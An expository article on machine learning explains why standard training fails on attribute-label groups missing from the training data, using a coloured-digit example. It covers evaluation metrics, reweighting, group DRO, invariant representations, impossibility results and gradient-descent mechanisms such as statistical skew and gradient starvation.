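# Why standard training fails on combinations of attribute and label that are missing from the data

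## Missing groups and how failure on them is measured

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, or labels. It might sort images of handwritten digits into twos and fours, or chest X-rays into healthy and diseased. A developer collects correctly labeled examples, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier until it labels most of them correctly. The classifier then usually works well on new examples that resemble the training examples. But it can fail badly on a combination of properties that never occurred in the training examples, even if each property was common there on its own. Suppose every four in the training data is green and every purple digit is a two. The classifier may call almost every purple four a two, even though it was trained on thousands of fours and thousands of purple digits.

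Such gaps can arise unintentionally. Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Attribute Bias with Adversarial Support-Matching*, point to clinical data, where healthy cases usually far outnumber diseased ones. A demographic can be well represented among patients overall but hardly appear among the diseased.

### Average loss and groups

The standard training method is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It needs a number for how bad each single answer is, which is the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so that 99% on the correct label costs about 0.01 and 1% costs about 4.6. ERM then picks the model whose loss, averaged over all the training examples, is lowest:

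$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, $n$ the number of examples and $\theta$ the model's adjustable numbers. In statistics, "risk" means expected loss, and "empirical" means that the average is taken over the sample rather than the whole population. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes the aim of ERM as low expected loss on data from the same distribution as the training set. ERM does not guarantee low loss on any other distribution.

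To describe what is missing from a data set, one needs a second property of the inputs besides the label. An attribute is any such property that the model can detect, like ink colour. The core feature is the part of the input that really indicates the label, in this case the shape of the digit. A group consists of all examples that share one attribute value and one label. With two digits and two colours there are four groups, and in the running example the training set contains three of them:

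| | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|
| **Two** | present | present |
| **Four** | present | absent |

The example comes from Kehrenberg and colleagues, who coloured images from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and their notation is convenient. Write $\mathcal{G}^{tr}$ for the set of groups in the training data and $\mathcal{G}^{te}$ for the set of groups in the test data, meaning the data on which the finished model has to work. The missing groups are those in the second set and not in the first:

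$$\mathcal{M} = \mathcal{G}^{te} \setminus \mathcal{G}^{tr} = \{(\text{purple}, 4)\}$$

Every attribute value and every label must also occur somewhere in training, or the problem would be hopeless. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) defines essentially the same situation under the name "compositional shift" and adds an assumption, often left unstated in other work, that each group looks the same in training and in use. For example, a purple four seen after training is an ordinary four in ordinary purple ink. Only the frequency of the groups changes between training and use.

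Mahajan and colleagues also rewrite the average loss by group. If $p_g$ is the share of training examples that belong to group $g$, and $R_g$ is the average loss within that group, then ERM minimises

$$R = \sum_{g} p_g R_g$$

For purple fours, $p_g$ is zero, so a model that gets every one of them wrong has the same training loss as one that gets every one right.

### Four situations that look alike

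Researchers use overlapping names for several kinds of gaps in training data. The table illustrates the differences with invented counts for the digit example. Its last two columns give the share of fours among the training digits of each colour.

| Situation | Green twos | Purple twos | Green fours | Purple fours | Fours among green | Fours among purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare group | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 50% | 1% |
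| One missing group | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Complete correlation | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Missing attribute value | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 50% | undefined |

Most of the literature studies groups that are rare rather than missing. The usual example is Waterbirds, a data set that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A training method can give those 56 images more weight, but reweighting has no effect on a group with no images. Mahajan and colleagues therefore treat rare and missing groups as separate problems. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish them less sharply and extend their own problem to groups that are present but too small to teach the model much.

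When one group is missing, colour fully predicts the label for purple digits but doesn't help with green ones. Kehrenberg and colleagues call this "attribute bias". The model must still use shape to tell green twos from green fours, so it does learn the core feature, but it may not apply that feature to purple digits.

Complete correlation removes even that requirement. Colour alone determines the label throughout the training set, so a classifier that uses only colour makes no training errors. Kehrenberg and colleagues regard this extreme as statistically intractable without a further source of data. It is easy to confuse with the previous case, partly because the illustration at the start of their paper shows complete correlation (purple twos, with green and red fours), while their main digit experiment removes only purple fours.

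A missing attribute value is a different problem from a missing combination. If all the training digits are green, colour cannot correlate with the label, so the model has no colour shortcut to learn. The risk is that purple ink is unfamiliar. In *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching*, an earlier version of the work, Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2022) ran the two as separate scenarios, calling the absence of purple fours "subgroup bias" and the absence of all purple digits "missing subgroup".

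*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of training methods, sorts data sets into four types of shift. One type, "attribute generalization", covers both missing combinations and attribute values that are missing entirely. The paper describes this type as attributes with no training data at all, but its formula sets the probability of an attribute value to zero given a label, and one missing combination can satisfy that. In practice, the benchmark checks whether any group in the test set is absent from training. The category therefore includes both NICO++, a collection of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six environments where some of the 360 combinations are empty, and Living17, which comes from a benchmark for attributes never seen in training. An overall result for "attribute generalization" mixes the two problems, so readers have to look at the individual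 data sets to know which problem it bears on.

A group can also be missing from the annotations while its examples are in the training set. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) deals with this case. Methods that rely on group annotations cannot target such a group, but ERM ignores the annotations and trains on the group's examples like any others.

### Measures of accuracy

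Accuracy is the share of examples that receive their correct label, and the measures in use differ in which examples they pool before taking that share. The finest division is the single group. Group recall is the share of a group's members that receive their correct label. Since all members of a group have the same label, this is the same number as the accuracy within the group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest such number over all groups in the test set:

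$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}^{te}} \text{acc}(g)$$

Yang and colleagues describe worst-group accuracy as a worst-case recall conditioned on the attribute. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that their measure "Robust TPR one versus rest" is equivalent to worst-group accuracy.

Worst-attribute accuracy is the accuracy on all purple digits or on all green digits, whichever is lower, regardless of label. Kehrenberg and colleagues call it "Robust Accuracy", which can be confusing because other authors use similar phrases for worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy is the accuracy on all digits, regardless of colour or label.

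Now take an invented model that is perfect on the three groups it saw in training and always wrong on the fourth, and test it on equal numbers from each group:

| | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|
| **Two** | 100% | 100% |
| **Four** | 100% | 0% |
| **Both digits** | 100% | 50% |

The model's average accuracy is 75%, its worst-attribute accuracy is 50% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. It calls every purple digit a two, but a reader who sees only the average accuracy would think the model mediocre, and one who sees only the worst-attribute accuracy might conclude that it guesses on purple digits. The measured results on Colored MNIST come close to this invented pattern and could be misread in the same way, because Kehrenberg and colleagues summarise them by saying that the standard methods do no better than random on the affected colour.

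Quite different models can have the same worst-attribute accuracy of 50%. One is a model that flips a coin for purple digits and is perfect on green ones. Its average accuracy is also 75%, but its worst-group accuracy is 50%. The other examples are a model that answers "two" to everything and a model that uses only colour and calls every green digit a four.

Worst-attribute accuracy and average accuracy can both hide failure on a single group. With two labels and groups of equal size, a worst-attribute accuracy of $r$ means that worst-group accuracy is between $2r - 1$ (or zero, if that is negative) and $r$. At 90%, the range is 80% to 90%, but at 50% it is 0% to 50%, so the measure is least informative when failure is severe. Average accuracy constrains worst-group accuracy even less. With four equal groups, an average of 90% can mean a worst-group accuracy anywhere from 60% to 90%, and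 an average of 75% can mean complete failure on one group.

Kehrenberg and colleagues also report ratios between attribute values, a practice from research on algorithmic fairness. Here "four" is the positive label. The true-positive rate for a colour is the share of its fours that the model labels as fours, and the true-negative rate is the share of its twos that the model labels as twos. They divide the purple rate by the green rate to get each ratio, and invert any ratio above one. For the invented model, the true-positive ratio is 0 and the true-negative ratio is 1, so the failure is among the fours. If purple twos had been the missing group, the true-negative ratio would have fallen instead. A ratio does not show how high the rates are, since rates of 80% and 100% give 0.8, and so do rates of 40% and 50%. Because of the inversion, it also does not show which colour has the lower rate.

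Worst-group accuracy is the most direct measure of the collapse, and it matters in practice because, according to *ProME* (2026), a method paper on group robustness, whether a deployed model is usable depends on its weakest group. However, Yang and colleagues found that worst-case precision tends to fall as worst-group accuracy rises. Precision is the share of examples given a label that really have it, so a model that does better on its worst group may also raise more false alarms. They also found that worst-group accuracy rises and falls with adjusted accuracy, the average in which every group counts equally. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) confirms this and uses adjusted accuracy as its main measure. Adjusted accuracy is a reasonable choice for ranking methods, but it doesn't show whether a model works on a missing group, since the invented model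 has an adjusted accuracy of 75%.

Averaging worst-group accuracies can also hide a failure. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) takes the accuracy of the worst of the four groups for each attribute and then averages over attributes, so 0% for one attribute and 90% for another would be reported as 45%. Mahajan and colleagues remove each group in turn and average the worst-group accuracies over the removals, though they also report the result for each removal.

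### What the test set has to contain

None of these measures can detect a failure on examples that the test set lacks. If the invented model is tested only on green twos, purple twos and green fours, its average, worst-attribute and worst-group accuracies are all 100%, and the true-positive ratio is undefined because there are no purple fours. This is normal because developers often set aside a random part of their data for testing, so if the data set has no purple fours, the test set has none either.

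The pooled measures are not much more informative when the test set contains only a few examples of the missing group. On a test set of 330 green twos, 330 purple twos, 320 green fours and 20 purple fours, the same model has an average accuracy of 98% and a worst-attribute accuracy of 94%. Worst-group accuracy is still 0%, but it is based on only 20 images and would be a noisy estimate in less clear-cut cases. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds within each class of their Waterbirds test set partly for this reason.

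They balanced the test set, then computed average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the skewed training set. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses the same weighting. This gives a sensible estimate of everyday performance when groups are rare. But a missing group has a training share of zero, so the invented model would have an average accuracy of 100% even on a test set full of purple fours.

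Kehrenberg and colleagues found a subtler problem with census data, where the task was to predict high or low income and the attribute was gender. Their first idea was to have equal numbers of men and women within each income class. But low incomes were much more common, so a classifier that predicted low income for everyone was about as accurate as the ordinary models while treating men and women identically. They therefore made all four groups the same size, which lowers that classifier's accuracy to 50%.

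Mahajan and colleagues observe that in most standard benchmarks for group robustness, every group is present in both the training and the test data. To create a missing group, they deleted one group from the training set and left the test set unchanged. They also deleted it from the validation set, which developers use to choose settings such as when to stop training. If purple fours had stayed in the validation set, the developers could have picked the version of the model that did best on them, and the group would no longer have been wholly unseen.

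## What the training data say about a group they do not contain

With equal numbers of green twos, purple twos and green fours in training, the group-by-group sum that ERM minimises becomes

$$R = \tfrac{1}{3}R_{\text{green 2}} + \tfrac{1}{3}R_{\text{purple 2}} + \tfrac{1}{3}R_{\text{green 4}} + 0 \cdot R_{\text{purple 4}}$$

Two classifiers that differ only on purple fours therefore have the same training loss, so the ERM objective doesn't favor either one. A larger data set of the same kind doesn't help, because the last coefficient is zero whether there are three thousand images or three million.

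A lemma in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* shows that any model whose group losses differ from the ERM model's must do worse on at least one group. The proof multiplies each group's loss by its share of the training data and adds up the results, which only works if every share is above zero. When the training data contain no purple fours, the lemma can fail, because another model could get all of them right, match the ERM model on every other group, and still have the same training loss.

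Guarantees for finite samples have the same gap. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) gives upper bounds on the error within each group, with $nP(g)$, the expected number of training examples from the group, in the denominator. The bound loosens as that number falls, and there is no bound when it is zero.

### Reweighting, resampling and group DRO

An obvious response is to give neglected groups more weight. The standard version, importance weighting, multiplies the loss on each training example by the ratio of how common such examples are in use to how common they are in training. Suppose that the four groups are equally common in use. Each of the three groups present in training then has a weight of $\frac{1}{4} \div \frac{1}{3} = \frac{3}{4}$. For purple fours the ratio is a quarter divided by zero, which is undefined, but the algorithm never runs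 into the problem because it has no purple four to attach the weight to. It minimises

$$J = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(R_{\text{green 2}} + R_{\text{purple 2}} + R_{\text{green 4}}\right)$$

while the loss in use is $J + \frac{1}{4}R_{\text{purple 4}}$.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, proved more generally that if the loss is always positive and the test data include a region that the training data lack, the weighted loss underestimates the test loss for every classifier. They also tested importance weighting on points scattered over a two-by-two grid of squares, with training data from the two left-hand squares only. It did well on one version of the task and failed completely on another. Their own method succeeded on both, but it used labelled examples from the squares that the training set lacked.

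Resampling replaces weights with copies, and it needs at least one purple four to copy.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average. Sagawa and colleagues define it as preparing for every possible mixture of the groups in the training distribution. The worst mixture always consists of a single group, so the method comes down to a maximum over groups:

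$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}^{tr}} R_g(\theta)$$

Purple fours are not in $\mathcal{G}^{tr}$, so their loss can never be the maximum. Group DRO protects against changes in the proportions of known groups, but not against the arrival of a new group. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a model with zero training loss is optimal for both ERM and group DRO. If several rules fit the training data perfectly, neither objective favors one over the others.

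### When the wrong rule has the lower training error

So far the training data are merely indifferent to purple fours. In many cases they are worse than indifferent, because they contain evidence for the wrong rule. Kehrenberg and colleagues set out the problem as a table of training probabilities, which looks like this for the digits:

| | Probability of "two" | Probability of "four" |
|---|---|---|
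| **Green** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Purple** | 1 | 0 |

Now consider a purple digit with some shape $s$. By Bayes' rule, and assuming that shape depends only on which digit it is,

$$P^{tr}(4 \mid s, \text{purple}) \propto P(s \mid 4)\, P^{tr}(4 \mid \text{purple}) = P(s \mid 4) \times 0 = 0$$

Every purple digit in the training distribution is a two, so the probability that a purple digit is a four is zero, however much its shape looks like a four. The best possible classifier for that distribution therefore labels every purple digit a two, and this is not a statistical mistake. Mahajan and colleagues describe the same obstacle for models that predict the whole group. ERM learns the probabilities of the training distribution, which are zero for any unseen combination, so it cannot match the test distribution.

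Kehrenberg and colleagues write the resulting classifier as a mixture of experts, a model that uses one property of the input to decide which of several sub-classifiers, or experts, should answer. In this case colour makes the decision:

$$c(\text{shape}, \text{colour}) = \begin{cases} c_{\text{green}}(\text{shape}) & \text{if the digit is green} \\ \text{"two"} & \text{if the digit is purple} \end{cases}$$

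The expert for purple digits gives the same output for every input, so the model can classify fours of other colors correctly and still misclassify every purple four.

How much does this classifier gain on the training data? Suppose that the handwriting is untidy, so that shape gives the right answer 90% of the time in every group. Compare a rule that uses shape for all digits with the mixed rule above:

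| | Shape alone | Shape for green, "two" for purple |
|---|---|---|
| Error on green twos | 10% | 10% |
| Error on purple twos | 10% | 0% |
| Error on green fours | 10% | 10% |
| Error on purple fours | 10% | 100% |
| **Training error (three equal groups)** | **10%** | **6.7%** |
| **Test accuracy (four equal groups)** | **90%** | **70%** |

With 1,000 training images per group, shape alone makes 300 mistakes and the mixed rule makes 200. The difference is 100 purple twos that look like fours, which the mixed rule gets right. On a test set with 1,000 images per group, shape alone makes 400 mistakes and the mixed rule makes 1,200. A developer who compared the two on held-out data from the same source as the training set would pick the mixed rule, because it is more accurate on that data.

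The mixed rule could be the right choice in use. Among purple digits, shape alone is wrong 10% of the time, while "always two" is wrong only on fours. If fewer than 10% of purple digits in use are fours, the mixed rule is more accurate overall, though it gets every purple four wrong. It is a bad rule only when purple fours are common enough in use, or important enough, to matter, and the training set contains no information about how common or important they are.

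Reweighting the three groups cannot reverse the ranking. In training, the two rules differ only on purple twos, where the mixed rule is better, so it has the lower error under any weighting that gives purple twos some weight. Balancing the colours widens the mixed rule's advantage. Purple twos then carry half the total weight, and the mixed rule's training error falls to 5%, against 10% for shape alone. Balancing the labels instead gives green fours half the weight and each group of twos a quarter, which puts the mixed rule's error at 7.5%. Kehrenberg and colleagues balanced the training data for their baseline methods in this second way.

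The two rules do equally well under group DRO. Each has 10% error on its worst training group, because the green digits are equally hard for both. In this example, group DRO therefore removes the incentive to use "purple means two" but provides no incentive to avoid it.

The mixed rule's advantage in training depends on how reliable the core feature is. If shape errs at a rate $e$, the shape rule has a training error of $e$ and the mixed rule has $\frac{2}{3}e$. At $e = 1\%$, the mixed rule is better by only a third of a percentage point. When shape is perfect, both rules have zero training error, but the shape rule has a test accuracy of 100% and the mixed rule 75%. Whether the model classifies purple fours correctly then depends on which rule the training procedure tends to find, and neural networks tend to rely on simple cues such as colour.

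The problem is more severe when colour and label are completely correlated in training. Suppose the training set contains only purple twos and green fours, and a rule based on shape errs 10% of the time. A rule based on colour alone makes no training errors, so it is the better rule on that set. On a test set with four equal groups, it scores 50% because it gets every example in the two missing groups wrong. If the shape rule also makes no errors, the training set is equally consistent with labels that mean "two or four" and labels that mean "purple or green".

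### Hiding the attribute also hides the label

One possible remedy is to hide the colour from the model, as many methods from fairness research try to do. They train an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers called a representation, and a classifier that receives only the representation. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the colour from the representation. The encoder is trained to make the classifier more accurate and the adversary less accurate. Ideally, the representation contains the shape and no information about the colour.

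When purple fours are missing, however, shape gives information about colour. Every four in the training set is green, while half the twos are purple, compared with a third of the training set as a whole. An adversary given only shape can therefore improve its guesses about colour, and the encoder can prevent this only by damaging the shape information. Kehrenberg and colleagues conclude that learning invariance from such a training set alone is bound to fail, because invariance to the attribute also means invariance to the label. Adjusting the relative strength of the reward and the penalty changes the compromise between the two aims, but no setting satisfies both.

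Information theory puts a number on the loss. Write $Y$ for the label, $A$ for the attribute and $Z$ for the representation. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, measured in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known, and the mutual information $I(Z;Y)$ is the amount by which knowing $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, proved that

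$$I(Z;Y) \le I(Z;A) + H(Y \mid A)$$

Any information $Z$ contains about the label either comes through the attribute or goes beyond what the attribute provides. The first part is at most $I(Z;A)$, and the second is at most $H(Y \mid A)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known.

Under complete correlation, colour determines the label, so $H(Y \mid A) = 0$. A representation that hides colour completely then contains no information about the label, and no classifier that relies on it can beat guessing. With one missing group, only part of the information is lost. A third of the training digits are fours, so $H(Y)$ is about 0.92 bits. Colour determines the label for the purple third of the digits but leaves one bit of uncertainty for the green two-thirds, so $H(Y \mid A)$ is about 0.67 bits. Even if shape is a perfect cue, a representation that hides colour completely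 loses at least a quarter of a bit of information about the label.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) express this in terms of error rates in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. If a classifier predicts "four" equally often for both colours, its error rates on green and purple digits add up to at least the difference between the true shares of fours. In the training data those shares are 50% and 0%, so the two error rates add up to at least 50 percentage points. A classifier can reach this minimum by labelling everything a two, which is wrong for half the green digits. It can also reach it by labelling every green digit correctly and half of the purple twos as fours. The second outcome results from forcing the purple digits, which are all twos, to look like the green digits to the classifier, when half of the green digits are fours. Kehrenberg and colleagues warned of this misalignment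 in the 2022 version of their work.

The conflict comes entirely from the missing group. If all four groups were present in equal numbers, half the digits of each colour would be fours, so shape would not help predict colour, and a classifier that used shape alone would fully meet both aims. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, point out more generally that when label and attribute are dependent, there may be no representation with all the label information and none of the attribute information. Deleting purple fours makes digit and colour dependent in the training data even if they are independent in the world.

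*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that methods that remove an attribute $A$ without knowing what the representation is for can keep at most $H(X \mid A)$ bits about the input $X$. If the input determines its colour, this is only $H(A)$ less than the total $H(X)$, and $H(A)$ is under one bit in the digit example. So an encoder could in principle keep nearly everything about an image, including the slant of the strokes, but would still have to lose some of what distinguishes a two from a four.

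In practice, methods of this kind may also fail because they don't hide the attribute in the first place. Li and colleagues tested six of them on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with blond hair as the label and sex as the attribute. They removed all blond men and all non-blond women from the training set, which left 89,754 images and a complete correlation between label and attribute. On a balanced test set, the ordinary classifier scored 66.1% and the six methods scored between 63.2% and 66.8%. On the two missing groups, the ordinary classifier and the best of the six both scored 33.9%. A classifier that relied only on sex would have scored 0% on those groups, so accuracy need not fall that far even when the correlation is complete. The estimated information about sex in the representations hardly changed, from 0.57 with ordinary training to between 0.55 and 0.57 with the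 six methods. Because the methods ended up so close to ordinary training, the experiment doesn't show what happens to accuracy when an encoder does hide the attribute.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

Could a cleverer algorithm get around all this? The best-known negative answer comes from work on domain adaptation, where a learner has labelled examples from one distribution, the source, and has to perform well on another, the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, give the learner more than ERM has, since it also receives unlabelled examples from the target. It receives no target labels. They then ask which further assumptions are enough to guarantee success, and consider three:

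- The unlabelled inputs in the source and the target are similarly distributed, as measured by the regions where two candidate rules disagree.
- Some rule in the class that the learner considers has a low error on both source and target.
- Any given input has the same label probabilities in both, an assumption known as covariate shift.

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a good common rule are sufficient together. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either of them. Without the assumption of similar inputs, there are source and target distributions on which every algorithm can fail, whatever the sample sizes. For each algorithm, some labelling of the target satisfies covariate shift and allows a good common rule, yet with probability at least one half the algorithm gets at least half of the target examples wrong. This holds even for very simple rules,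 such as a single cut-off on a line.

The proof constructs a source and a target that share no inputs. It then gives the target two opposite labellings, both compatible with everything the learner sees. Any classifier's error rates under the two labellings add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. Covariate shift holds trivially because, with no shared inputs, no input can be labelled differently in the two distributions.

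The argument carries over to the digits if shape is a perfect cue. Suppose the labels in one task distinguish fours from twos, while in another they distinguish green fours from everything else, which is labelled "two". The three training groups have the same images and labels in both tasks, but the correct answer for a purple four is "four" in the first and "two" in the second. Shape alone gives the correct label for all four groups in the first task, and the mixed rule does so in the second. The two rules disagree only on purple fours, which make up none of the training data and a quarter of the test data. The assumption that fails is therefore that training and test inputs are similar. Adding unlabelled purple fours wouldn't show which task is intended, because the images would be the same in both.

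Ben-David and colleagues also show that reweighting the source to resemble the unlabelled target can reduce or increase the error, and that the learner cannot tell which from its data. They describe two tasks with the same labelled source and unlabelled target. In the first, ordinary ERM gets every target example wrong, and reweighting brings the error down towards zero. The second task reverses the target labels, so ERM gets every target example right and reweighting pushes the error towards 100%.

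These worst-case results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible labelling, but they don't imply that an algorithm will fail on the labelling that actually occurs. A method that assumes shape means the same thing in purple ink as in green will do well on real digits, because the assumption is true of them. Unlabelled data can also be useful when stronger assumptions hold. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related. But they also describe settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the target.

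The missing information about purple fours must therefore come from outside the labelled training set, as further data or as an assumption about how digits and colours combine. Mahajan and colleagues prove that three of the four groups are enough under one such assumption, that label and attribute each add a separate term to a score that determines how likely each image is. Plain ERM makes no such assumption, so how the model classifies purple fours depends on the network's design and training.

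## Why training settles on the attribute

When shape is a perfect cue, the shape rule and the mixed rule fit the training data equally well, so the training procedure determines which one the model learns. For neural networks, that procedure is almost always gradient descent, which starts from small weights and repeatedly makes the small change that would lower the training loss fastest. Some rules are easier to reach this way than others, and learning becomes very slow once the loss is near zero.

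### A classifier with two weights

A model small enough to work out by hand shows much of the behaviour. Each digit is described by two numbers, shape and colour. Shape $s$ is $-1$ for twos and $+1$ for fours. Colour $c$ is $-k$ for green and $+k$ for purple, so $k$ is the strength of the colour signal relative to shape. The classifier computes a score $w_s s + w_c c$ and predicts "four" if it is positive. The label $y$ is $-1$ for twos and $+1$ for fours. The margin of an example is its label times its score, which is positive when the prediction is right, and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$, as in logistic regression. The training data has no purple fours and the two labels are balanced, so green fours carry half the weight, and green twos and purple twos carry a quarter each.

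At zero weights every example pulls equally hard for its weight, so the first step follows the average of $y(s, c)$:

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1, k) + \tfrac{1}{4}(1, -k) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1, -k) = \left(1, -\tfrac{k}{2}\right) \propto (2, -k)$$

Colour gets a negative weight because purple goes with "two" in the training data. A purple four is encoded as $(1, k)$ and has a score proportional to $2 - k^2$, so the classifier gets it wrong once $k$ exceeds $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41). It then gets green twos wrong too, because a green two, $(-1, -k)$, is the negative of a purple four. But green twos are in the training set, so their loss goes up and later training steps correct the mistake.

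If a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on this loss eventually approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. This classifier has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. That means $w_s + k w_c \ge 1$ for green twos and $w_s - k w_c \ge 1$ for purple twos and green fours. Adding the two conditions gives $w_s \ge 1$, so the smallest solution is $(1, 0)$. It uses only shape and classifies purple fours correctly for any $k$, so the missing group doesn't force a collapse by itself.

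### Slow convergence and statistical skew

Training approaches that solution very slowly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed a four-point task in which the attribute agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the training data. The digit example is the same problem with $p = \frac{3}{4}$, because the loss depends only on the products $y(s, c)$.

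Late in training, each example pulls with a force of roughly $e^{-\text{margin}}$ times its weight. The colour weight stops moving when the pull of the green twos balances that of the other two groups:

$$\tfrac{1}{4}e^{-(w_s + k w_c)} = \tfrac{3}{4}e^{-(w_s - k w_c)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad k w_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 3$$

So the colour weight never returns to zero. It only becomes less important relative to the shape weight, which grows like $\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. Colour contributes about $\ln 3 / (2 \ln t)$ as much as shape, or 8% at $t = 1{,}000$ and still 4% at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$.

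Nagarajan and colleagues call this mechanism statistical skew. Early in training, when all examples contribute about equally to the gradient, the weights pick up the correlation between attribute and label. The gradients then shrink as the loss falls, so removing that correlation from the weights takes exponentially long. They proved that the $1/\ln t$ rate holds for a wider class of linear tasks, with a factor that increases with $p$.

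To isolate the effect in neural networks, researchers added an artificial attribute to digit images and to photographs of objects. In the control dataset, every image appeared once with each attribute value. The researchers then copied the images whose attribute agreed with the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying doesn't move any data points, so it doesn't change the maximum-margin solution. Yet networks trained on the dataset with the added copies were more vulnerable to changes in the attribute than those trained on the control dataset.

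Most classifiers also add a constant $b$, called an intercept, to the score, which makes the margin of a purple four equal to that of a green two plus $2b$. If $k$ is above $\sqrt{2}$, the green twos misclassified after the first step push the intercept below zero. For a period of training after that, the classifier gets all three training groups right but purple fours wrong. Stopping as soon as training accuracy is perfect would therefore misclassify the entire missing group. Further training would fix this, because the maximum-margin solution still uses shape alone.

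### Noise and geometric skew

The maximum-margin classifier gets purple fours right only if the data are clean. Take $k = 2$ and add one badly written purple two with a shape value of $+0.1$, slightly on the fours' side. Shape alone can still separate the classes with a cut-off at 0.55, but the nearest examples are then only 0.45 from the boundary. The new maximum-margin solution has weights $(1, -0.275)$ and an intercept of $-0.55$, which increases that distance to 0.96. It narrowly misclassifies even a perfectly written purple four. The scores below are for well-written digits, and a positive score means "four".

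| Classifier ($k = 2$) | Green two | Purple two | Green four | Purple four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the first step | +2 (wrong) | −6 | +6 | −2 (wrong) |
| Maximum margin, tidy data | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Maximum margin, one untidy purple two | −1 | −2.1 | +1 | −0.1 (wrong) |

Nagarajan and colleagues call a broader version of this effect geometric skew. They passed MNIST digits through a fixed random layer, fitted a maximum-margin classifier to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and found that the weights it needed grew with the number of training images. They suspect, but don't prove, that this is because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult images.

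Suppose an attribute agrees with the label for most images. In the digit example, this majority would be purple twos and green fours, and the minority would be green twos. Classifying every image by shape requires large weights, of total size $\lVert w_{\text{all}} \rVert$. A classifier can instead use the attribute for the majority and shape only for the minority, where the attribute is misleading. Because the minority is small and contains few difficult images, this takes a much smaller shape weight, $\lVert w_{\min} \rVert$, plus a modest weight on the attribute. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights overall, so it uses the attribute.

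For an attribute with values $\pm 1$ and the ratio $r = \lVert w_{\min} \rVert / \lVert w_{\text{all}} \rVert$, they proved that the attribute's weight satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{attribute}} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{r} - 1$$

If $r$ is below $\frac{1}{16}$, the weight is above one half, and reversing the attribute is enough to make a margin of 1 negative. If $r$ is close to 1, the weight must be close to zero. In the matching experiment, which reversed the correlation at test time, accuracy fell progressively as the training correlation rose from none to complete.

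*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result without any difficult examples. The core feature was always exactly $\pm 1$. The attribute was ten times as large and agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 further inputs were pure noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% accuracy on the training data but under 40% on test data in which the attribute agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The model used the attribute for most examples and the noise to memorise the exceptions. The maximum-margin solution does this because a large attribute needs only a small weight.

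### Gradient starvation

A further mechanism comes from the way the standard loss distributes its pull. An example to which the model gives a probability $q$ of the correct label pulls on the score with a force of $1 - q$. At 50% the force is 0.5 and at 99% it is 0.01. Once a quickly learned cue has settled an example, that example contributes almost nothing to learning other cues. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a formal definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ the trained model's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

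$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

Making one feature stronger weakens the network's learned response to another. This provably happens when the two features have different strengths and the training examples couple them, for networks wide enough to behave almost linearly in their weights.

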